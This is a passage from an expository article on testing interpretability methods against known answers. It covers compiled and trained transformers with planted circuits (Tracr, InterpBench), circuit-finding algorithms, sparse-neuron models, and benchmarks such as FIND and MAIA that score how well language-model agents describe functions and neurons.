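| First MLP | checks whether the token is an x | `is_x` = 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second attention layer | averages `is_x` over the positions so far | `frac_prevs` = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
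| Second MLP | none | nothing |

The two idle layers are there because the architecture always alternates attention layers and MLPs, starting with attention.

The averaging happens in the only head of the second attention layer. An attention head gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and other positions 0. A marker at the start of the text gets 50, so that the head looks at it only when it has selected nothing else. At the letter c, the head selects three positions, and each receives a weight of

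$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100}+e^{50}+e^{0}}\approx\frac13$$

The head therefore writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A circuit finder should return this head and the first MLP, which supplies the marks the head averages.

### A perfect score on a compiled network

Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, soon tested it on compiled transformers, and Lindner and colleagues report that it succeeded. ACDC overwrites the value passing along a connection and deletes the connection if the output changes by no more than a chosen threshold. Its main rival at the time, subnetwork probing, trains a mask over the network's components, with an objective that favors both preserving the behavior and leaving components out. Gupta and colleagues report that the two methods did about equally well on the few tasks in those early comparisons.

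A method that finds the circuit of the fraction program without error has passed a lenient test. The idle layers in a compiled network contain only zeros, so a script that lists the layers with nonzero weights would find the same circuit without running the network. Someone who picked two of the four layers at random would be right one time in six.

Compiled networks are also easy to interpret in other ways. Each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and anyone can read the variables off the activations. Each network performs only one task, so a method doesn't have to separate the circuit for that task from those for other tasks. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

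Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept the other weights fixed. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed one stored the place as a single number. Training only this matrix had changed how the network worked, so the program was no longer an exact answer key.

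Other tests use real models and treat circuits that people found by hand as the known answer. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tested a fast circuit finder this way. Their method trains a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of a model's attention heads for ten short texts. In half of the texts, the model has to use the circuit to predict the next word. The other half are similar but have no correct continuation. The method records each head's strongest latent on each text, then selects the heads for which many of these latents occur only with the first kind of text. It takes seconds, and on three tasks it matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC and subnetwork probing, except that ACDC did better on one task when the methods had to take connections into account.

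When an algorithm is scored against a circuit that researchers found in a trained model, a high score shows agreement with those researchers, who may have been wrong. Gupta and colleagues examined the best-known of these circuits, which GPT-2 uses to decide which of two people received something. Some heads outside the circuit affected the answer more than some heads inside it. Overwriting the first MLP changed the answer in 99.9% of cases, yet this MLP is not part of the circuit, because the researchers who found the circuit had studied only attention heads. An algorithm that included the MLP would score lower, even though including it is probably correct.

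### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, contains trained networks with circuits that the researchers chose in advance. Their training method depends on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces a chosen component's activations with those from another input, the source. In the fraction program, if the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a a a a", replacing the output of the first MLP sets `is_x` to 0 everywhere. The network then outputs 0 at every position, although the base contains two x's.

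Let $H$ be the intended circuit, here a compiled transformer, and $N$ the network in training. Each step $V$ of the circuit has an assigned component $\Pi(V)$ in the network. $\text{Int}(N,b,s,U)$ is the output of $N$ on base $b$ after component $U$ takes its value from source $s$. Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, minimizes

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(H,b,s,V),\;\text{Int}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

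An intervention on a step of the circuit should therefore have the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. This loss says nothing about components with no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues add a strictness loss for each such component $U$:

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\;\text{Int}(N,b,s,U)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Overwriting a component outside the circuit should leave the answer correct. A third loss trains the network to give the right answers when nobody intervenes.

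Gupta and colleagues explain the need for strictness with a network of three nodes that should compute $3x+2$. Only one node belongs to the circuit, and it should do the whole calculation. Suppose that training instead produces

$$A=2x,\qquad B=x,\qquad C=A+B+2$$

where $C$ is the assigned node and also gives the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the network correctly answers 5 for the base. Overwriting $C$ with its source value gives 17, exactly as the intended circuit requires. The original loss is therefore zero, even though $A$ and $B$ do most of the work. Overwriting $A$ with its source value, 10, changes the answer from 5 to 13. The strictness loss penalizes this change, which pushes the network to do the whole calculation inside $C$.

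Components outside the circuit often affected the output in networks trained without the strictness loss. When the loss was used, overwriting any single outside component changed the output in at most 9% of cases in the fraction network and at most 4% in the other main networks.

InterpBench has 86 networks. One follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit, and the other 85 follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, which Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer built with the help of language models. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while most compiled ones have one or two, so a method has spare heads to reject. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed 100% of both kinds of intervention on validation data. Some of the 69 later networks fall slightly short, with scores such as 99.6%.

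To test how realistic the networks are, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the fraction task, they compared the distributions of weights in one layer using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the ordinary network was 6.87 for the compiled transformer and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds, removed the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies averaged 0.80 for strictly trained and ordinary networks, and 0.57 for compiled and ordinary ones.

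These checks show that the new networks are less peculiar than compiled ones, which is a low standard. Shuffling all the weights in a layer would not change their distribution. Networks trained without the strictness loss also did slightly better on both checks (0.12 and 0.86), so neither check shows whether a network relies only on its intended circuit.

### Which methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main networks. Besides ACDC, they ran two versions of subnetwork probing, one that masks whole components (node-level) and one that masks connections (edge-level). The other two methods use gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates, rather than measures, the effect of overwriting each connection. It multiplies the change in the value passing along the connection by the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. This is fast, but the estimate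 is reliable only for small changes. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the original and overwritten values, much as the integrated gradients saliency method does between two images.

The score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

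ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing (p about 0.0004), although the early comparisons had found little difference between them. A random ACDC score is higher than a random node-level probing score about 74% of the time. Plain EAP did worst, scoring lower than ACDC in 91% of such pairs. EAP with integrated gradients was not significantly different from ACDC (p about 0.10). Edge-level subnetwork probing was significantly worse than ACDC (p about 0.03), but only by a small margin.

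ACDC usually did at least as well on the compiled transformers as on the trained ones. Its score for connections was lower on the compiled version in only five tasks. This supports the suspicion that methods do well on compiled networks partly because those networks are easy.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that plain EAP may have failed partly because of the testbed. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. For example, when a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that answer's score has a magnitude of only 0.0001. But small gradients could explain a poor AUROC only if they shrank unevenly across connections or examples, because shrinking them all by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged.

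The failure did not recur when Tan, Maynard and colleagues reran all five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). The table gives medians over these networks. Precision is the share of returned connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the method returned. For both measures, each method could return at most as many connections as the circuit has.

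| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Plain EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Plain EAP comes close to ACDC here, though its mean AUROC is lower, at 0.896, so it still did badly on a few networks. The two experiments used partly different networks. Tan and colleagues also used separate validation networks to choose whether each method should rank connections by signed or absolute scores. That choice could matter a great deal for EAP, since a connection with a strongly negative score ranks last by signed score but near the top by absolute score. Whatever explains the difference in results, the earlier one does not show that plain EAP cannot find circuits in networks of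 this kind.

The table also shows that a method can have a high AUROC and still recover the circuit poorly. The median true circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections in its network. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average true connection still has about 12 false ones ranked above it (5% of 247). The top 15 connections could easily form a circuit that is largely wrong. Each of the three best methods missed more than 40% of the true circuit in the median network.

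Even the ranking of the methods depends on how one computes the AUROC. The values in the table use every threshold for methods that score connections, and all 16 available settings for ACDC and subnetwork probing. When Tan and colleagues instead compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP with integrated gradients had the highest median. ACDC dropped below two of their new methods, one of which rose from 0.887 to 0.950.

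### How well is the circuit known?

Gupta and colleagues consider their benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. This is the easier-case argument again, but here it also requires the answer key to be right. There are two reasons to doubt the key, or at least its scope.

The training only ensures that the circuit holds for inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, a component outside the circuit may affect the output. Even on familiar inputs, such a component can add a constant. If an attention head outside the circuit always adds 2 to the result, swapping its activations between inputs changes nothing and the strictness loss is satisfied, but setting the head to zero would change every answer.

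Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing a single component outside the circuit changed the output every time in one network, which compares how many brackets a text has opened and closed. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts the network in a state it never normally reaches.

In another check, which is harder to dismiss, they replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their averages at once. If those components were constant, this would change nothing, because each average would equal the original activation. Yet in the fraction network, almost none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. In the 14 networks that classify tokens, accuracy after the replacement ranged from 63% to 100%.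 Averaging one component at a time had almost no effect, so the outside components must matter in combination. Many small effects may add up, or one component may compensate when another is averaged.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual activations produced by such a large intervention. But most tests of a circuit also produce unusual activations for the same reason, since they remove everything outside the circuit. For the 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues changed the training so that it overwrites a random half of the outside components at once, which discourages components from backing each other up. On the main 16 networks, a method that returns an extra component may be less wrong than its score suggests.

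The answer key also identifies only whole components. A head's function can depend on the positions it attends to or on the information it copies from them, and the training doesn't determine which. The benchmark therefore counts a whole head as found if a method selects any part of it.

The other doubt is whether the testbed is fair to all methods. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks to ignore interventions outside the circuit, and ACDC decides whether to keep a connection by intervening on it, so the training in effect removes noise from the signal that ACDC measures. It doesn't help methods that depend on something else, such as gradients that perfect training has flattened. Both versions of EAP scored high in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, which is evidence against a simple bias toward ACDC. But EAP approximates an intervention, so the testbed may still favor methods that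 use or approximate interventions.

InterpBench is a suitable test of the claim that a method finds the components that change the answer when their activations are swapped. For that claim, the training only ensures that the answer is known. InterpBench is a weaker test of the broader claim that the method finds how a network performs a task, because part of the answer is assumed in the definition of a circuit. Tan and colleagues found that a circuit can reproduce a network's behavior well and still be a poor match for the circuit that the experimenter put there. Subnetwork probing, which learns masks that preserve behavior, returned circuits that preserved the network's behavior better than those of their own method, which they had trained on known circuits. But the node-level version of subnetwork probing matched the known circuits less well.

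### When the construction fails

Tan and colleagues needed more networks with known circuits because their method learns from examples. The method, a graph neural network, passes information between related connections and predicts which of them belong to the circuit. They took 30 candidate tasks from TracrBench and applied InterpBench's training procedure. They reloaded each trained network from its saved weights and tested it on new inputs. Eight networks reproduced the behavior of their program, 21 did not, and one program took too long to compile.

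A network that gives wrong answers cannot be following the intended circuit accurately. Without this check, a circuit finder could have described the 21 networks correctly and still failed the test. Compiling a program into a network guarantees that the network contains the known circuit, but each trained network has to be verified individually. The check also affects which tasks remain in a benchmark, since it excludes programs that are hard to train into a network.

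Tan and colleagues also found problems in InterpBench. One released network is defective, and 56 others contain at most 8 different circuits. This is probably because many of the TracrBench programs apply one function to each number separately. A single MLP that works as a lookup table can double a number, cube it or take its cosine, so these different tasks can share a circuit. Some networks have a true circuit of only one to three connections. An average over all 86 networks would mostly measure how well a method finds a few very simple circuits.

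With these duplicates removed, Tan and colleagues trained their graph network on 25 cases and tested it on 16 others. Using the ten fixed circuit sizes, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946. When they stopped information from passing between connections, the median was still 0.926, so most of its success came from properties of individual connections. The method succeeded on circuits it had not been trained on, but all the networks came from the same training procedure, and strict training may leave recognizable traces on the components it trains the network not to use. A method that learned to recognize these traces would do well on every network in the benchmark and fail on ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

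### A language model with sparse neurons

InterpBench's networks perform small, artificial tasks. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, propose a testbed that processes natural language. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories and changed its MLPs so that only a few neurons can be active at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)$$

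TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. In the main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 are active at each position. Each active neuron adds its own vector, a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activation. The output is therefore a sum of a few vectors from a large known dictionary, which is the kind of sum an SAE is meant to recover.

This is a known answer, but to a narrow question. In any transformer with ordinary MLPs, the output of an MLP is a sum of known neuron vectors, and the new feature here is how few of them are active. Whether each neuron stands for one meaningful feature is a separate question, which Korznikov and colleagues investigated with an automated description method. A language model described 100 neurons, then used its descriptions to predict which of 20 new passages would activate each one. It was right 86.6% of the time,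 compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. The neurons are clearly easier to describe, but this evidence comes from an interpretability method, so it cannot serve as an independent answer key for such methods.

The sparse transformer also has no known circuit. Korznikov and colleagues found circuits in it by searching for small groups of neurons that preserve a prediction. One prompt is about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, and the model predicts the final word, "eat". With only 11 MLP neurons active, the model kept 95% of the probability it gave that word. Switching off only those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95%. The sparse transformer is an easier subject for circuit finders, but nobody planted these compact circuits, so they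 cannot show whether another circuit finder is right.

It is more useful for methods that recover dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues compared an SAE, which reconstructs an MLP's output, with a transcoder, which predicts that output from the MLP's input. They gave both the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. For each true neuron vector, they measured the cosine similarity to the closest vector the method had learned, then averaged over all neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. A dictionary of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true vectors but was far from recovering them.

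The transcoder had an advantage because it had exactly the same form as the MLP it was imitating. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a different number of active latents or a different rule for choosing them. The transcoder still scored higher in every comparison, for example 0.661 to 0.378 with four active latents. But its overall structure still matched the MLP's well, and it may be less suited to an ordinary MLP with many active neurons.

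The SAE's low score is evidence against the claim that an SAE recovers the true dictionary whenever the data are a sparse sum. Its decoder could have held all the true vectors, but its encoder also has to identify, from 256 numbers, which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors produced the sum. A simple encoder may be unable to do this even with the right dictionary. One could test this by fixing the decoder to the true vectors and training only the encoder. If this SAE also reconstructed the output badly, the encoder's limits would explain at least part of the failure. If it reconstructed the output well, training would be the more likely cause.

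## Describing functions whose definition is known

A circuit finder identifies components but not what they do. Researchers increasingly use language models to experiment on a component and then describe its behavior in words. To check such descriptions against known answers, several groups have written functions themselves and had a language model describe those instead of real neurons.

The first such tests were small. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 and wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" as a check. For comparison, OpenAI published descriptions of 307,200 real neurons, according to its summary of the same title.

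In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 functions, which they call modules. Each has a key phrase, such as "related to math". An embedding model turns the input and the key phrase into vectors representing their meaning, and the module returns a higher value the closer the two vectors are. To describe a module, their method feeds it the three-word phrases in a collection of texts and has GPT-3 summarize some of the phrases that get the highest values. GPT-3 proposes five descriptions, then writes ten sentences that fit each one and ten that don't. The method keeps the description for which the module's response differs most between the two sets of sentences.

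The method recovered 88% of the key phrases when it searched texts on the module's own subject, and 67% when it searched texts belonging to a random module. The second figure is the better guide to performance on real neurons, because nobody knows in advance which texts are relevant to a real neuron. For the key phrase "ungrammatical", the method produced "language". Singh and colleagues point out that some modules may represent their key phrase badly. The vector for an ungrammatical sentence might not be close to the vector for the word "ungrammatical", in which case the method's output may describe the module better than the key phrase does.

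### Over two thousand functions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a much larger test, *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description), for which they wrote 1,000 functions of numbers, 1,000 functions of strings and 275 functions of words.

The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and square roots. To make them harder, the researchers added or multiplied two functions in 15% of cases. They added random noise to the output of another 15% and trained a small neural network to imitate the formula in 15% more. They also corrupted 15% of the basic functions by making them return noise around a fixed value on part of the number line. For example, a function might return $|x|$ everywhere except between 0 and 10.

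Most of the string functions apply two operations in a row. One of them reverses a word and then replaces every "a" with "b", so "apple" becomes "elppa" and then "elppb". A function that reverses the word and moves its last letter one step up the alphabet would also return "elppb". Part of the task is therefore to choose inputs that tell such functions apart, such as "banana", for which the first returns "bnbnbb" and the second "ananac".

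The word functions imitate neurons and other parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to words on one topic and 60 respond to words on either of two topics. The other 75 look up facts, such as the capital of a country, and two thirds of them are corrupted on part of their domain. One of the corrupted functions returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested three ways of describing a function. In the first, an agent (a language model that can run the function) chooses its own inputs and decides when to stop. The second is a baseline, modelled on an earlier method, MILAN, that uses only a fixed set of examples. For word functions, these are ten words from human-written lists, two related to the function and eight unrelated. The third gives the agent those ten words to start with.

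### GPT-4 and the road-transport function

One function returns a number near 1 for words associated with road transport and near 0 for others. GPT-4 began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" scored 0.98 and the others scored less than 0.002. The next six words were mostly emotions but included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). GPT-4 then proposed that the function might respond to transport, and tried "train" (0.13), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004), along with some unrelated words. Finally, it tried "motorcycle" (0.95) and "scooter" (0.54), as well as "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" (each about 0.001), and described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

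This description is nearly right, but GPT-4 had evidence that it was too broad, since a train is also a ground vehicle and scored only 0.13. GPT-4 also had no basis for limiting the description to vehicles, because it never tried a word like "highway". It was lucky that its first list of six words included "car". A function for arachnids would have returned nothing informative for those words.

To score a verbal description, a second language model reads it and picks which of three examples fits. For a description of road transport, the choices might be "highway", "Athena" and "GPU". Random guessing would score 0.33 on average. For numeric and string functions, the agent that wrote the description also writes code, which the researchers compare with the real function.

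| Functions | Scoring | Agent alone | Fixed examples | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | code, small error allowed | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | code, exact match | 0.23 | | |
| Strings | choice of three | 0.82 | | |
| Words on a topic | choice of three | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | choice of three | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results are now more useful as evidence about the test than about what language models can do. The weakest model, Llama-2, is useful as a control. It often made up outputs instead of running the function, and as an agent it scored 0.33 or 0.34 on strings and topics, which is what guessing would give.

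### Failures of search

The score for topics rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when GPT-4 was shown ten words, two of them on the topic. If the second model guesses when a description is useless, only about a third of GPT-4's descriptions were useful without those words, and five sixths were useful with them. GPT-4 could usually name a topic once it had two words that triggered the function, but it had trouble finding such words because it tended to start with simple ones like "apple" and "dog".

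The score makes this problem look more serious than it is for a real neuron. The usual procedure for describing a neuron starts with the passages that activate it most, and these serve the same purpose as the supplied words.

GPT-4 missed the corrupted regions in almost all cases, although the instructions had warned that the function might behave unexpectedly for some inputs. If the corrupted region is South America, which has about 12 of the world's 195 countries, ten countries chosen at random will miss it with probability $(183/195)^{10}\approx0.53$, and fifty will miss it with probability 0.04. Trying one country from each continent would find the exception, so GPT-4's failure comes from its choice of inputs.

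The same weakness would appear with a real neuron that has a small exception, and the agent would get no warning of it. The easier-case argument applies here because the cause of the failure doesn't depend on anything artificial about the function. Collecting the passages with the highest activation wouldn't help either, because the neuron doesn't activate on the exception.

In at least one failure, GPT-4 tested the right inputs but misread the outputs. The numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x=5.7$. GPT-4 tested every integer from −50 to 50 and received the values 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but it placed the drop between −6 and 0.

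### One set of answers, two verdicts

On string functions, the same agent scored 0.23 when its code had to match exactly and 0.82 when its description was used to pick the right output from three choices. Part of the gap comes from guessing, which scores 0.33 with three choices and almost nothing on exact matching. Most of it comes from vague descriptions. "Reverses the word and changes a letter" is enough to pick "elppb" over the outputs of two unrelated functions, but not enough to write the correct code. An agent may also understand a function but make a mistake in the code, so exact matching can understate what it understood.

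The relevant score is 0.82 for the claim that language models can say roughly what a component does, and 0.23 for predicting the component's output on a new input.

Code is not always the stricter measure. Suppose a function returns $|x|$ except between 0 and 10, where it is corrupted and returns about 64. A program that ignores the corruption is badly wrong on that interval, but it still counts as a success because its average squared error between −128 and 128 is only 2.4% of the function's average squared value, below the 10% threshold.

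Only two of the ten questions about each corrupted factual relation concerned the corrupted region, so descriptions that missed the corruption lost few points. Corrupted relations even scored slightly higher than intact ones. Having GPT-4 compare each description directly with the true one did not solve this, because GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same.

Schwettmann and colleagues checked that their test could be passed. Given the true description, the second model picked the right example 96% of the time for strings and at least 98% of the time for words. This oracle check rules out the worry that good descriptions fail. It doesn't show that poor descriptions fail, which would require scoring deliberately vague ones.

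### When a language model plays the neuron

FIND's numeric and string functions are mostly ordinary code, so their definitions are exact. The word functions are different. Schwettmann and colleagues told Vicuna-13B, a small language model, to answer 1 if a word is related to the topic and 0 otherwise. The function's output is

$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives the two answers. What the researchers know for certain is the instruction, and Vicuna may not follow it.

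Vicuna did fairly well on average. Words that people had listed for a topic scored 0.85, and words listed for other topics scored 0.08. But the results varied widely between functions. Words about hiking scored only 0.38 on the hiking function. Words about art scored 0.99 on the art function, but unrelated words also scored 0.46. Another function, for "the relationship of an element to its class", gave 0.89 to its own words and 0.71 to unrelated ones. An agent that said this last function responds to nearly everything would fail the test even though its description was correct. Vicuna also looked up only 91% of facts correctly.

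The ground truth for these functions is therefore approximate, and Vicuna's errors may have caused some of the agents' failures. Rescoring the agents without the functions that Vicuna implements badly would show how many.

### Synthetic neurons for images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to vision in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their agent, MAIA, describes neurons in image models by generating and editing pictures and observing how the neuron responds. To test it, they built 85 synthetic neurons. Each uses an object detector to look for a concept specified in words, and the detector's confidence is the neuron's activation. About half of the neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as a truck or a train, and still others respond to one concept only when another is present, such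 as a dog with a leash.

Human judges saw the true definition and two descriptions, and chose the description that fitted better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of cases, and to those of human experts, who had used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons, in 53%. These figures measure which description was better, not whether either was correct. If the definition is "tail", a description that mentions animals would beat one that mentions wheels, though neither is right. Matching the experts is therefore good evidence for MAIA only if the experts were usually correct, which a forced choice cannot establish.

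Rott Shaham and colleagues confirmed by hand that the detector could find every concept, so the answer key is probably more reliable than Vicuna's. This check also made the test easier, because it excluded every behavior the detector cannot handle. Some real neurons detect edges, and others respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tires, but the test has no synthetic version of either.

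### Newer models and newer tests

Some later benchmarks still hide a function but no longer present it as part of a network. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses 96 hidden systems, including logic circuits, ciphers and game opponents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) compares models that see only randomly chosen inputs with models that can also choose their own. This comparison is cleaner than FIND's, where people who knew the answer supplied the fixed examples.

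*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to FIND and uses the trained networks of InterpBench. It traces each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits back to a step in the original program. The agent is given the list of components in a circuit and five examples of the network's input and output. It must assign each component one of five role labels, describe what the component does, and identify the task the network performs. Unlike in FIND, the agent can read and overwrite activations.

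| Model | Role label | Component description | Task description | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role labels, which appear to be the best result, are the easiest to guess. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, and the labels "aggregator" and "router" together occur 43 times, so every head seems to have one of these two labels. If so, labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, a score of 0.64, which is only slightly below Qwen's 0.67.

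An agent can also work out the task from the examples without studying the network. When Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without their prescribed procedure, it described the task correctly as often as their own agent. But it overwrote activations in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit.

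The descriptions of components are a better test, and the best models scored a little under 0.6 on them. GPT-5.4 scored low partly because of problems with its code. On a sample of 17 components, human raters judged its plans for testing a hypothesis to be the soundest, but almost half of its code failed to run. These code failures are evidence against the agent as a whole, not against GPT-5.4's ability to interpret a component.

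Khan and colleagues then tested three of the models on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Of ten components, Claude described eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one, although Gemini had written the best component descriptions on the benchmark. Ten components is a small sample, and the researchers had to establish the correct roles with their own experiments. A plausible reason for the reversal is that some of the ten components carry information about the answer without affecting it, and Gemini often mistook such information for a cause. In InterpBench, training ensures that the circuit's components do affect the answer, so this mistake would rarely make a description wrong.

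Published explanations of real circuits have drawbacks as answer keys. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 with those of human researchers for six published analyses. The agent seemed to do well, but no better than Claude did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request. There was also evidence that Claude had memorized at least one of the analyses, and some of the published descriptions were doubtful. For example, one attention head was described as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Testers can avoid doubtful descriptions by writing the function themselves, and can also avoid memorization if the function is new.

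### Neurons without a short definition

People write a test function from a definition, usually a short phrase, but training a network involves no such phrase. A pass therefore shows that a describer can find the words for a component when suitable words exist, not that they exist for a given neuron.

FIND's two-topic functions and MAIA's truck-or-train neurons imitate neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but only in the simplest case, where there are two clearly named concepts that count equally. In both tests, the agent was also told that there might be more than one concept. A real neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to four others. *NeuronScope* (2026) finds that methods that give such a neuron a single description produce vague generalizations. An agent that misses the second topic of a FIND function will probably do worse on a neuron like this, but one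 that finds both topics may still fail on it, because the FIND function is much easier to describe.

Evidence from real neurons gives little reason to assume that success on known functions carries over to them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The neurons also had little causal effect on how the network handled the concepts described. FIND could not have revealed this second problem, because its functions do not feed into a larger network. OpenAI noted about its own method that a neuron that activates on periods might signal that a capital letter comes next or might count sentences. A description of what triggers the neuron would be the same in both cases.

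Some neurons may have no correct description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) rejects comparing descriptions with a single "correct" text, partly because some neurons respond to graphical patterns that have no name. MAIA's results on CLIP, an image model, are consistent with this. For 40 neurons from CLIP's last stage, pictures that should activate the neuron according to MAIA's description produced an average activation of 4.90, compared with 1.39 for neutral pictures. For ten neurons from the first stage, the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, so the descriptions were almost useless for predicting activation. The experts' descriptions of a few of these neurons were no better.

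MAIA sometimes returns no description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports rerunning it on about 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in another because the first run produced nothing. This could be a software fault or the right response to a neuron with no describable pattern. The synthetic tests cannot distinguish the two, because every synthetic neuron and every topic function in FIND has a correct description. They therefore do not penalize a method for always offering a plausible phrase, whatever the neuron does.

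## Testing the scores that judge neuron descriptions

Researchers usually score a description of a real neuron by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. This score may be unreliable, but they can run a known-answer test on it too. They take a neuron whose correct description they know, make the description worse in a controlled way, and check that the score falls.

### Dogs, cats, pets and animals

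Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng developed two tests of this kind in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They first built a framework, NeuronEval, that expresses 18 metrics, some from 19 earlier studies and some standard in statistics, as functions of two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a$ records how strongly a neuron responds to each input in a dataset. The concept vector $c$ records whether the description fits each input, according to human raters, existing labels or a model.

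Their example uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to pets, so $a=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Three of the metrics are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|c|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|+|c|-a\cdot c}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of pictures that activate the neuron, $|c|$ the number that fit the description, and $a\cdot c$ the number that do both. IoU stands for intersection over union. The description "animal" fits all six pictures, so its recall is 3/3, its precision 3/6 and its IoU 3/(3 + 6 − 3).

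| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
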